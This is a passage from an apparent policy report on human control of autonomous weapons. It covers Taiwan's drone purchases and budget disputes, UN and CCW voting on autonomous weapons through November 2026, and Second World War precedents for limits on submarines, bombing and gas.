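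None of these articles binds a drone crew. On this evidence, Taiwan seems never to have made a specific promise about human control, so it has none to keep or reinterpret. This is partly because Taiwan is excluded from the UN and the CCW, so nobody asks it to put a position in writing. But it could copy the measures in the Political Declaration into a military order without any other state's consent.

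### Drones against an invasion fleet

The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A landing ship doing 15 knots could cross it in under five hours, but would have to slow down near a beach to unload. The Cabinet's June 2026 plan provided for 1,446 coastal reconnaissance drones, 208,200 coastal attack drones and 1,320 unmanned boats by the end of 2031, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), the English-language service of Taiwan's national news agency. As the names suggest, the reconnaissance drones would look for ships near the coast, and the attack drones and boats, built for one-way missions, would hit them.

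By Molloy's estimate, Ukraine used about that many drones of all kinds every month in 2025. Taiwan might need a large share of that number in a single day. If its commanders wanted to send 10,000 attack drones in the six hours during which a first wave approaches and begins to unload, they would have to launch almost 1,700 an hour, six times Ukraine's average rate. If each flight took half an hour, more than 800 pilots would have to be flying at once.

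Taiwan could train 800 drone pilots or many more, but keeping 800 video links open while Chinese ships and aircraft jam them would be harder, even if pilots on distant beaches could share frequencies. At least at first, jamming in the strait would probably be a stronger reason for autonomy than a shortage of pilots.

The problem is worse when the target is moving. If a landing ship is 20 kilometres offshore and its escorts can jam a drone's radio from 10 kilometres away, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link after six minutes. It needs six more to arrive, by which time the ship has moved nearly three kilometres. If the pilot has not locked on before the link drops, the drone's software has to search the stretch of water a person chose and select the ship itself.

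There are ways to avoid this. A ship is large and stands out against a flat sea, so a good camera might lock on to it from much farther away than it could to a truck, at least in daylight and clear weather. A pilot could also steer a fibre-optic drone to the ship in this example, although waves might catch the cable. The case for letting the drone search is strongest at night, in bad weather and farther out.

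Anti-ship missiles have worked in a similar way for decades. The crew fires at a ship that radar has detected, and the missile uses its own seeker to find the ship at the end of its flight. Taiwan already relies on such missiles. Its previous special defence budget, NT$240 billion for 2021 to 2026, focused heavily on anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles and naval construction (Global Taiwan Institute, 2026). A drone sent after a ship that someone has already identified is comparable to a cheap, slow missile, but a drone that circles over an area for an hour may find a ship that nobody has seen.

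The strait is also one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and China has rehearsed carrying army vehicles on civilian ferries. In the Red Cross's terms, a landing ship is a military objective by nature, whereas a ferry becomes one through its use. From above, a ferry carrying tanks looks much like one carrying passengers trying to leave. Letting drones that search for their own targets attack only warships would deal with much of this problem, and piloted drones would handle any attacks on ferries. But this limit would also give China a reason to put more troops on ferries.

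### Purchases to September 2026

In November 2025 the government proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$40 billion). In May 2026 the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, the opposition parties that control the legislature, cut the ceiling to NT$780 billion and restricted the budget to arms bought from the United States (Taiwan's Presidential Office, budget review, 2026). This removed domestically made drones from the budget. The special act kept an American anti-armour drone missile system, along with howitzers, rocket launchers and anti-tank missiles.

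The Cabinet then asked for a separate special budget of NT$210 billion for domestic drones. AsiaOne's *Taiwan president pushes $8b military drone bill ahead of crucial vote* (2026) reports that President Lai Ching-te argued for it on the eve of the vote and that his government said the purchase could not be delayed. On 27 August the legislature rejected it and passed the opposition's drone act instead, by 60 votes to 50. Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026) reports that the act sets aside NT$40 billion a year for six years through the ordinary budget. After a late compromise, it also covers the three types of drone and boat that the ministry had asked for.

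A week later the Cabinet tried again with a supplementary budget. It includes NT$55.9 billion for drones and boats (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget*, 2026), nearly NT$16 billion more than the drone act provides for a whole year. The president cannot promulgate the act unless the premier countersigns it. The premier had not yet decided whether to do so, and he had refused to countersign several other opposition laws. The act takes effect only six months after promulgation (黃, *藍白版無人機條例三讀 6年2400億、藍讓步納「院版」意見*, 2026).

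| Date | Item | Number | Money | Status at early September 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Drones with AI and machine learning | Nearly 1,000 | Not given | Planned for 2024; deliveries not given | Tu and Shan |
| June 2024 | Altius-600M drones from the American company Anduril | Not given | Not given | In service; first live firing in November 2025 | O'Connor |
| October 2025 | Domestic drones | About 100,000, of which 48,750 for defence | NT$44.2 billion | Approved by the Cabinet; funding then before the legislature | O'Connor |
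| May 2026 | American anti-armour drones | Not given | NT$1.8 billion in the first year | Budget passed | Focus Taiwan |
| June 2026 | Domestic attack and reconnaissance drones, unmanned boats | 210,966 | NT$210 billion | Rejected on 27 August | Focus Taiwan |
| August 2026 | Drone-related spending in the annual budget | Not given | NT$63.4 billion | Passed on 14 August | Focus Taiwan |
| September 2026 | First batch of the same three types, for 2027 | Over 40,000 attack drones, 600 reconnaissance drones, 100 boats | NT$55.9 billion | Proposed by the Cabinet | Focus Taiwan |

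The numbers cannot be added together, because the September request revives part of the plan that the legislature rejected in August. Details of the American and earlier domestic purchases come from two weekly digests, O'Connor (2025), in *Weekly Taiwan Arms Sales Tracker*, and O'Connor (2025), in *Weekly Taiwan Arms Update*. Most of the large figures are for planned purchases. By early September Taiwan had fired one type of American loitering munition in an exercise and approved money for more American drones, but its largest domestic order still had no secure funding. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, calls the political support for such orders "wobbly" and notes that investors in the island's drone industry were left uncertain. It argues that being seen to oppose drones outright would be too politically risky for the opposition's leaders.

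### What the drones could do without an operator

The budgets identify drones by where they fly and what they are for, but don't specify what a drone does when its link fails. "Coastal attack drone" could mean an aircraft that a pilot steers all the way to the target, one that finishes the dive by itself, or one that searches for ships. The ministry's 2024 term "AI drones" is also ambiguous, since machine learning can be used to recognize targets or only to steady the flight. The Altius-600M can stay in the air while its operator looks for a target, and that endurance would be just as useful if software did the searching.

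The drone act does not distinguish between these possibilities either. It defines unmanned vehicles as "autonomous or remotely controlled systems" and lists attack among their uses. A drone that chooses which ship to attack and one that a soldier flies by remote control therefore fall into the same legal category, and the same funds can buy both.

Price is unlikely to settle how much the attack drones' software will decide. If the whole NT$55.9 billion went on 40,000 attack drones, each would cost about NT$1.4 million, or US$44,000. The true price must be lower, since the money also has to cover 600 reconnaissance drones and preparations for the boats. But even a drone costing a tenth of US$44,000 could carry a targeting module as cheap as Ukraine's. The software's role would then depend on what the ministry orders and on later updates.

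The planned mix of drones hints at what the ministry may want. The whole programme would have 144 attack drones for each reconnaissance drone, and the first batch about 67. The crew of one reconnaissance drone could pass the positions of several ships to many pilots but could hardly check dozens of attacks, so either the attack drones' pilots or the software would have to identify the ships.

Hung and Lu report in *Trump Signs Defense Bill With More Military Support for Taiwan* that the United States is considering a joint drone programme with Taiwan under its 2026 defence act. Any version for American forces would fall under the US directive on autonomy in weapons, so a jointly designed drone might come with a confirmation step. But the directive does not bind Taiwanese commanders, who could switch that step off if the software allowed it.

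### What Taiwan has done with the time

Unlike Ukraine, Taiwan has had years to write rules while not under attack. It has used that time partly to study technology abroad. In mid-2025 the Defence Ministry sent a team to an AI exhibition and to start-ups in the United States (李, 史 and colleagues, 2025, *國防部整評司114年「臺美國防創新交流」*). That September another team visited an arms fair in London to find out about new technology and off-the-shelf products (苗, 史 and colleagues, 2025, *國防部整合評估司赴英執行114年「國防創新交流」出國報告*).

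The legislature has also written rules for drones, mainly about who makes them. The drone act favours Taiwanese products, requires a trusted supply chain and bars companies and individuals from China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Newtalk's *立院通過無人載具條例改列年度預算* (2026). The Economy Ministry must set up at least three sites to test flight controls, anti-jamming systems and combat readiness. Each year the two ministries in charge must brief lawmakers on purchases, production targets and the accreditation of manufacturers. The reported subjects of these briefings do not include human control.

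Much of the scrutiny adds pressure to buy faster. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, investigated whether the Defence Ministry was absorbing the lessons of the war in Ukraine, including software-defined warfare and resilient communications. Its inquiry report (2026) found that qualified manufacturers widely complained that reviewing each case separately seriously slowed purchasing. After the special budget was defeated, the Cabinet's spokesperson, Michelle Lee, expressed regret and told reporters that national security could not wait.

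Taiwan thus has much of the urgency of a country at war, but not the experience. Ukrainian soldiers learned to distrust early guidance software because they saw it steer drones toward puddles. Taiwanese crews have to rely on exercises, manufacturers and other countries' reports, so they may trust the software too much, or reject it for faults that have since been fixed. They would also have little time to correct either mistake. Ukraine has changed its drones and how it uses them over more than four years of fighting, whereas Taiwan could fight the most important hours of its war with the settings its drones had at the start.

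Cathy Fang, an analyst at a government-funded Taiwanese institute, worries instead about delay. Drone technology in Ukraine can change every three to six weeks, so Taiwan could miss about eight to 17 rounds of improvement in a year, she said in Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026). She wants the ministry to buy drones in successive batches so that it can improve communications, autonomy and sensors as it goes. A rule about who decides would stay current longer than a detailed technical rule written today, which might well be out of date by the third batch. The ministry could revise the technical part with each order.

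A better objection to publishing rules is that China would read them. If Taiwan announced that no drone may attack without a person's approval at that moment, Chinese planners would know that enough jamming would stop the drones. Deterrence may depend on their believing that jamming would not be enough. Taiwan could meet most of this objection by publishing the principle and keeping secret the settings, such as where the drones may search, for how long and which ships they may attack. It could state, for example, that a named commander must authorise any search by autonomous drones, for a limited area and time, and only after someone has confirmed an invasion fleet there.

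That would allow drones that search for targets, so it would be less strict than the Geneva Call booklet's guidance for Ukrainian crews. It would still be more specific than anything Taiwan is known to have adopted. Taiwan cannot blame a lack of time, since the Ukrainian drone forces' lawyers helped write the booklet during a full-scale war.

Both laws give Taiwan convenient occasions to address human control of weapons. If the AI act covers the Defence Ministry, the ministry's rules are due by January 2028. If the drone act comes into force, the ministry will have to ask the legislature for money every year, and lawmakers could then ask what the new drones do when they lose the link to their operators. Examiners at the new test sites could also check whether a drone searching for targets attacks a fishing boat.

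## How the threatened states vote and negotiate on autonomous weapons

Taiwan has no vote at the UN. Ukraine and Israel do, and the General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Ukraine supported the first resolution and abstained on the second, while Israel abstained on both and opposed the third. None of the resolutions limits any weapon or requires a person to approve an attack, so the votes are better evidence of what each government wants from the negotiations than of either one backing away from human control while at war.

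### What a vote commits a state to

The Assembly decides by majority, but only Security Council resolutions are binding, as Computer Weekly points out. An Assembly resolution can call for diplomatic work, such as a report or a round of talks. The 2023 resolution put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's agenda for the following year, so every UN member could raise the subject there, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

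A treaty mandate is a decision to start negotiating binding rules. The mandate itself doesn't bind anyone's soldiers, but without one diplomats have no authority to produce a text that would. The CCW decides by consensus, so any state party, including Ukraine, can block a mandate by objecting. In its account of the 2024 vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the powers that had repeatedly used this rule to block treaty negotiations.

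Consensus also hides what states think. If Russia, Israel and Ukraine all disliked a proposal, Russia could object and the other two could stay silent without revealing their views. A recorded vote makes each state's choice public. After the first such vote on autonomous weapons, in November 2023, the German campaigner Marius Pletsch said it had given his coalition its first broad picture of how states vote on the issue (*Large majority against killer robots*, 2023).

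Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) calls the 1 November 2023 resolution the first ever on autonomous weapons. By then, Ukraine had been fighting the full-scale invasion for 20 months, and Israel had been at war for less than four weeks. Their votes are therefore limited evidence of how war affected either state's position, because neither has a peacetime vote to compare with its later ones.

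### The record since 2023

Each resolution goes through two votes, first in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and some weeks later in the full Assembly. The table gives the full Assembly's votes for 2023 to 2025 and the committee's for 2026. "For or absent" means the state either voted in favour or did not vote. A dash means the state's vote is not established.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (committee) |
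|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour–against–abstaining | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | 163 in favour |
| Ukraine | In favour | Abstained | For or absent | – |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against | – |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | – |
| United States | In favour | In favour | Against | – |
| Estonia | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent | – |
| Latvia | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent | – |
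| Lithuania | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent | – |
| Poland | For or absent | Abstained | Abstained | – |
| Romania | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent | – |

The number of votes in favour is a poor measure of how strongly states support the resolution because it depends on which states are present. In 2023 the resolution received 164 votes in the committee but only 152 in the full Assembly a few weeks later. Readers can likewise infer little about Ukraine's position from the 163 votes in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The number of opponents is more informative. It doubled from three to six in 2025, and the new opponents included Israel and the United States.

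Ukraine may well have returned to supporting the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, but its vote is uncertain. The United Nations press service named every state that opposed the resolution or abstained, and Ukraine was not among them, so it was either one of the 164 states in favour or one of the 16 members that did not vote. Its delegation was evidently present, because at the same meeting it abstained on one resolution about outer space and voted against another. If Ukraine did not vote on autonomous weapons, it probably chose not to, which would be close to an unrecorded abstention.

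### What changed in the text

Ukraine does not appear to have publicly explained its 2024 abstention. For 2025, Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the states that explained their votes on autonomous weapons, and neither Ukraine nor Poland is among them. The United Kingdom also spoke for a group of states that the list does not name, so either country could have been included. Without a stated reason, the best evidence is how the resolutions changed from year to year.

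The 2023 text asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The 2024 text went further by setting up talks in New York, open to all UN members, and by noting the Secretary-General's calls to urgently conclude a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) welcomed the New York talks as the first to include all states. Ninety-six states attended the talks in May 2025.

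The next resolution did not renew them. It encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" without specifying where, and it quoted the Secretary-General's remark that the work in the CCW was "moving in the right direction", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Although the sponsors had dropped the rival forum, they were more explicit about negotiating, and asked the CCW's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations".

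This helps show what a state objected to. In 2025, a government that disliked the New York talks had less reason to abstain, while one that disliked the idea of a treaty had more reason to. Israel and Russia fit the group that disliked the idea of a treaty. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Israel's delegate objected that the text insinuated that the experts' work would lead to a legal framework, which was not their mandate. Russia's delegate made much the same complaint about the paragraph on negotiations. India, by contrast, moved from abstaining to voting in favour. Its delegate thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum.

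Eight of the 15 states that abstained in 2024 neither abstained nor voted against the resolution in 2025: India, Fiji, Syria, Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states. Of these, only India has an explanation on record, and the others may have had different reasons.

### Why Ukraine abstained in 2024

Military need could explain Ukraine's abstention in 2024, but it does not explain well why Ukraine stopped abstaining in December 2025. By late 2024 Ukraine was buying drones with AI functions by the thousand, and its diplomats may not have wanted to encourage rules that could one day deprive it of them. Ukraine needed such drones even more by December 2025, so if need had been decisive, it would probably have kept abstaining or joined the opponents. Ukraine also co-sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on AI in the same period, so it was not avoiding UN statements about military AI in general.

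Other countries' votes are also evidence against a simple link between danger and abstention. The UN roll call for 2024 shows that South Korea voted in favour, although it has lived under threat from North Korea for decades. So did Georgia and Moldova, which both have Russian troops on their territory, and Finland and Norway, which border Russia.

The pattern looks more regional, with Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania all abstaining. These states consult one another closely about Russia. Ukraine depends on the other five for political support, and on Poland and Romania for supply routes as well. The six were not following a NATO line, because most of the alliance, including the United States and the United Kingdom, voted in favour. They did not follow the United States in 2025 either, when it voted against. Their diplomats may have agreed to abstain, or the six governments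 may have read the text and reached the same conclusion independently, and the roll call does not show which. Poland's decision to go on abstaining in 2025 suggests that any coordination was loose.

A preference for the CCW over the Assembly explains more of the record. It explains why Ukraine accepted a report in 2023, balked at parallel talks in 2024 and stopped abstaining once the text no longer included them. It would also explain the behaviour of the Baltic states and Romania.

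Ukraine prefers the CCW even though Russia can block anything there. A state under invasion has reason to fear rules that it would obey and its enemy would not. A similar fear of one-sided limits led several of the same states to withdraw recently from the landmine treaty. A majority in the General Assembly could start a process that Russia ignores, whereas the CCW can adopt only texts that Russia does not object to. The CCW also gives Ukraine a veto, which it lacks in the Assembly.

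The protection is incomplete because a CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it. Russia could allow a protocol to be adopted and never join it, though Ukraine could also decline to join.

On this evidence, Ukraine most likely abstained because it was concerned about the forum, and probably also because it wanted to keep its options open. That conclusion would be much weaker if Ukraine deliberately did not vote in 2025. Either way, abstaining broke no promise about human control. Even the 2025 resolution only stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force".

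### Israel and the United States move to "against"

Israel's votes are easier to interpret because it explained the last one. It objected to language that pointed towards a treaty, which is consistent with its 2024 claim to the Secretary-General that existing law is sufficient. It did not criticise human control in its explanation, so the vote is best read as a firmer defence of its earlier position.

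Israel may also have found it easier to vote against the resolution once the United States did. In 2023 and 2024, a vote against would have put Israel with Russia and Belarus and against its closest ally. In December 2025 the Assembly passed separate resolutions on autonomous weapons, military AI in general, and AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Israel, the United States and Russia voted against all three.

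Russia and the United States gave different reasons for their opposition. Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and needs no modernising, and that such weapons can be more effective than a human operator and make errors less likely. The United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it opposed the new resolution because the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance of AI. Klare connects the change to President Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

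The United States, which was not being invaded, therefore made the sharpest reversal in the table. An election changed its vote within a year, whereas Israel's position on a treaty has been much the same throughout the war. Anyone who uses these votes to measure how war affects a state's commitments has to allow for domestic politics.

States can withhold support for opposite reasons. China abstained, but its delegate said that it wants a legally binding instrument, though only after states agree on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The delegate complained that the resolution ignored lethality and so covered too many weapons.

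The Assembly also voted on individual paragraphs in 2025, at the request of the United States, Iran and Russia. The sentence about future negotiations passed by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, twice as many abstentions as on the whole resolution. Some governments were evidently willing to support the resolution but not that sentence. Fewer states took part in the paragraph votes, so the drop from 164 votes in favour of the resolution to 138 for the sentence makes the reluctance look greater than it was.

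### The approach to the Review Conference

The CCW's members hold a Review Conference about every five years, where they can decide on new protocols. The one scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 coincided with the end of the experts' mandate. The 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let the experts draft what a treaty might contain without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

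In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 states, 70 of them CCW members, favoured moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

The experts adopted their final report that same week. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on the text. In the CCW, this means that none of the treaty's 128 members objected, not that they all wanted a new treaty. Reuters (2026) had reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law adequate.

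Two meetings suggested that procedure could also cause trouble. The annual meeting of the CCW's members in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate revived a dispute about whether outside organisations may speak (*Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026, an automatic UN transcript). Russia would accept the rules of procedure only on the understanding that such organisations kept to their specialities and made no accusations against member states. If they ignored this, the delegate warned, the decision to confirm the rules would be "null and void". The understanding applied only to that meeting, so Russia could raise the matter again in November.

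Russia loses little by disputing who may speak. Such a dispute can use up as much time as a debate on the treaty itself, without requiring a government to discuss weapons or defend its reasons for opposing a treaty. The complaint may also be sincere, because Russia has objected to criticism from observers since 2022. Either way, the dispute takes time from a conference that has five days to reach a decision.

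### What happened in November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding protocol. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This category is broader than the one used for September's count of 76, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that 22 governments changed their minds.

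Jurist reported that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots'* (2026), published on the afternoon of the last scheduled day, blamed Russia in its headline for the lack of progress. The conference ran over into Saturday.

Campaigners had good grounds for accusing Russia of obstruction, but the United States also opposed a treaty, preferring voluntary norms. Its opposition alone would have prevented a mandate for binding rules.

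When the conference opened, the Ukrainian news agency UNN listed Israel with the United States and Russia as an opponent of binding rules. Israel had little need to argue against such rules in Geneva because two larger powers were already doing so, which makes its role in the outcome hard to judge.

Ukraine's position is the least clear. The Guardian reportedly placed it among the states willing to accept a new protocol. No known statement by the Ukrainian delegation confirms this, and the campaigners' total of 98 neither confirms it nor rules it out. The report is plausible, because Ukraine's foreign minister had proposed adding to the law of war in 2025. But accepting a protocol in principle would have committed Ukraine to almost nothing that week, because nobody had agreed on its content, Ukraine could have declined to join it later, and everyone expected Russia and the United States to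 block it. Such acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of Ukraine's position than a statement of which limits it would accept on its own drones.

The conference agreed on a compromise under which the experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the experts finish drafting it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Beatrice Fihn, a campaigner for international law, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

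The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one because it allows the experts to write an instrument rather than only its elements. It changes nothing on the question that divides the members, since any of them can still veto a binding protocol in 2028.

Leaving open whether the text will be binding also affects how states draft it. Suppose the experts discuss a rule that an operator must be able to deactivate a drone after launch. A state that expects a voluntary framework can readily accept the rule, since it would risk only some embarrassment by ignoring it. But a state that expects a treaty has to consider whether its drones could comply when jammed, and it will want exceptions. While both outcomes remain possible, cautious governments will probably negotiate as if the text might bind them, which could produce a text that is both weak and non-binding.

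The delay matters most to states that are already buying these weapons. By the end of 2028, Ukraine may have received all the guided drones it now has on order and updated their software many times, and Taiwan may have received its first large batches. Rules that would have shaped a purchase in 2026 would by then require an army to change equipment its soldiers rely on.

### A way around the veto

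Supporters of a treaty have another route within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General then asks all members for their views. If a majority (currently 65 states) agrees, the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to every state (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), and neither Russia nor the United States could prevent it from meeting.

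In September, 70 members supported negotiations, five more than the proposal would need. But some of them may want to negotiate only if the major military powers take part. A conference would also have to decide how to adopt its text. If it followed the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus, Russia could attend and block the protocol.

An Article 8 proposal would at least produce a better record of what the threatened states want. The Secretary-General would write to Ukraine and Israel, but not Taiwan, to ask whether they support negotiating a treaty. Each would have to answer yes or no, or be seen not to answer.

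## Landmines, submarines and poison gas: earlier limits tested by war

A binding protocol on autonomous weapons, if states ever agree on one, could fail in the first war that tests it. In the Second World War, navies broke a precise rule on submarines that their governments had reaffirmed three years earlier. The main European armies all had poison gas but hardly used it against each other, even though the limit on gas was weaker.

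### The submarine rules of 1936

The London Protocol of November 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and close to land or another ship. More than 40 states, including Germany, accepted the protocol.

A submarine captain who obeyed the rule gave up his main protection, concealment. He had to surface, stop the merchant ship and wait beside it while its crew climbed into lifeboats. The submarine had no room for them, and a single shell could sink it. Britain made this more dangerous by arming its merchant ships and telling their crews to report submarines by radio. In October 1939 the Admiralty also told the crews to ram submarines.

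Germany ordered its submarines to follow the rule when the war began. On the first evening, one of them torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people, apparently because the captain took it for an armed cruiser. Hitler, who still hoped that Britain would make peace, then forbade attacks on passenger ships. But his naval commander, Erich Raeder, kept asking for exceptions, and Hitler granted them. From late September 1939, submarines could sink ships that used their radios when stopped, and by mid-October they could sink almost any enemy merchant ship. In August 1940, Germany declared a zone around Britain in which they could sink neutral ships too.

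Britain allowed its submarines to sink ships on sight off Scandinavia in the spring of 1940. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Some of the German exceptions were defensible, since a merchant ship that carries a gun and reports submarines is helping to fight. A submarine captain who obeyed the rule also put his crew at risk. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in a similar way. The rule remained law, but after that judgment it was unclear who would enforce it.

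### Restraint on bombing civilians

No widely accepted treaty dealt specifically with air raids. Lawyers drafted one in The Hague in 1923, but governments never adopted it. In 1938 the League of Nations Assembly resolved that deliberately bombing civilians was illegal and that airmen could attack only military objectives they could identify. On 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians in undefended towns. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same.

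Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month and argued that it was a defended city. Britain and Germany still largely spared each other's cities for eight months, after which restraint gave way in steps:

- On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed more than 800 people. The next day the British War Cabinet allowed raids on oil and railway targets east of the Rhine.
- On the night of 24 August German crews dropped bombs on central London, probably by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the following night.
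- On 7 September Germany began mass raids on London.
- In December, after the German raid on Coventry, the Royal Air Force (RAF) aimed at the centre of Mannheim instead of a particular factory.
- On 14 February 1942 a British directive made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main object of the bombing.

Retaliation drove some of these decisions, but so did the limits of the aircraft. British bombers suffered such heavy losses by day that they switched to flying at night, when they could rarely find a factory. A British study of aerial photographs in 1941 found that, of the crews who reported attacking their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The RAF chose targets large enough to hit rather than give up most of its raids on Germany.

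British ministers kept telling Parliament that the bombing targets were military, while what counted as a target widened from a refinery to the district around it and then to the town. They never announced that they had dropped the distinction between civilians and military objectives. Allied bombing eventually killed several hundred thousand people in Germany.

### The ban on gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war but not its possession. Many members, including Britain and France, reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. The United States and Japan had signed but not ratified the protocol when the Second World War began. Italy had ratified it but still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

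In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany exchanged assurances that they would observe the ban. Britain came close to breaking it the following summer. General John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches. One of his officers objected that some people would then begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill had the aircraft and gas prepared anyway, but the Germans never invaded.

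In July 1944, as German flying bombs hit London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany could retaliate and gas might hamper the Allied armies in France. He gave way, complaining that he could not overcome "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". Germany had thousands of tonnes of the nerve agent tabun. The Allies had none, but Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies probably had it too.

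The restraint was narrow, since Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers and gas vans, and Japan used gas against Chinese troops. Ethiopia and China had little means of retaliating with gas, whereas Britain and Germany could have gassed each other's cities. Fear of retaliation therefore probably explains much of the restraint, though the British officer's objection shows that moral revulsion also had some influence. Many soldiers also disliked gas because the wind could blow it back, and an army that used it had to fight in masks and cross ground it had contaminated.

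### Legro's test

Jeffrey Legro, an American political scientist, used these three cases in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) to test whether the strength of an international rule predicts how well states keep it. He measured strength by specificity, durability and concordance. Specificity is how simply and precisely the rule defines what is allowed and forbidden. Durability is how long the rule has existed and how well it has withstood violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept the rule, as shown by their treaties, their diplomacy and the conditions they attach to accepting it.

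On these measures, the submarine rules were the strongest, the gas ban came second and the limits on bombing were the weakest. But warring states abandoned the submarine rules first, so a rule's strength did not decide how long restraint lasted.

Legro found that organisational culture, meaning a military service's beliefs about what kind of war it fights and how, was a better guide. A navy that sees sinking merchant ships as the purpose of its submarines will plan for it, promote officers who are good at it and treat the enemy's conduct as a reason to begin. A service that considers this method marginal will train for something else, and its commanders will probably advise against it when a politician asks.

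| Limit | What the rule's strength predicts | What military culture predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks | The most restraint | Germany's navy presses to attack merchant ships; Britain's, built around battleships, does not | Germany abandoned most limits within weeks, and Britain relaxed its own months later |
| Gas | Some restraint | Neither army presses to use it | The ban largely held between them |
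| Bombing civilians | The least restraint | The RAF presses to bomb Germany; the German air force, trained mainly to support armies, is less eager | Mutual restraint lasted eight months, and Britain went on to make cities its main target |

Legro reconstructed each service's beliefs from sources such as planning documents, exercises, regulations and internal letters, separately from the wartime decisions he wanted to explain. This guarded against circular reasoning, since someone who knows that the RAF bombed cities could read a culture of bombing into its past. RAF leaders had argued since the 1920s that bombing an enemy's homeland could win wars, and that it justified having an air force independent of the army.

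The more serious objection is that states did what they expected to benefit them. Britain depended on merchant shipping and Germany did not, so Britain would have wanted limits on submarines whatever its admirals believed. Legro had already tested this explanation in his book *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) and concluded that military culture explained states' choices better. His answer is persuasive for bombing, because Britain began its raids on the Ruhr when Germany had the larger bomber force, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone. It is less persuasive for gas, because the British chiefs explicitly weighed retaliation, and Italy and Japan used gas where they had little retaliation to fear.

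Legro did not conclude that rules are useless. Hitler kept to the submarine rules for a few weeks because he cared how Britain and neutral states would react. Three limits in one war are also a small sample, and military culture changes too slowly to explain the timing of every decision.

### Five states leave the landmine treaty

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, or Ottawa Convention, scores well on all three of Legro's measures. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer mines that explode when a person comes near. The treaty allows no reservations. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), citing the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. A mine is also about the simplest weapon with a human out of the loop, because the person who chooses where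 to lay it does not decide whom it kills.

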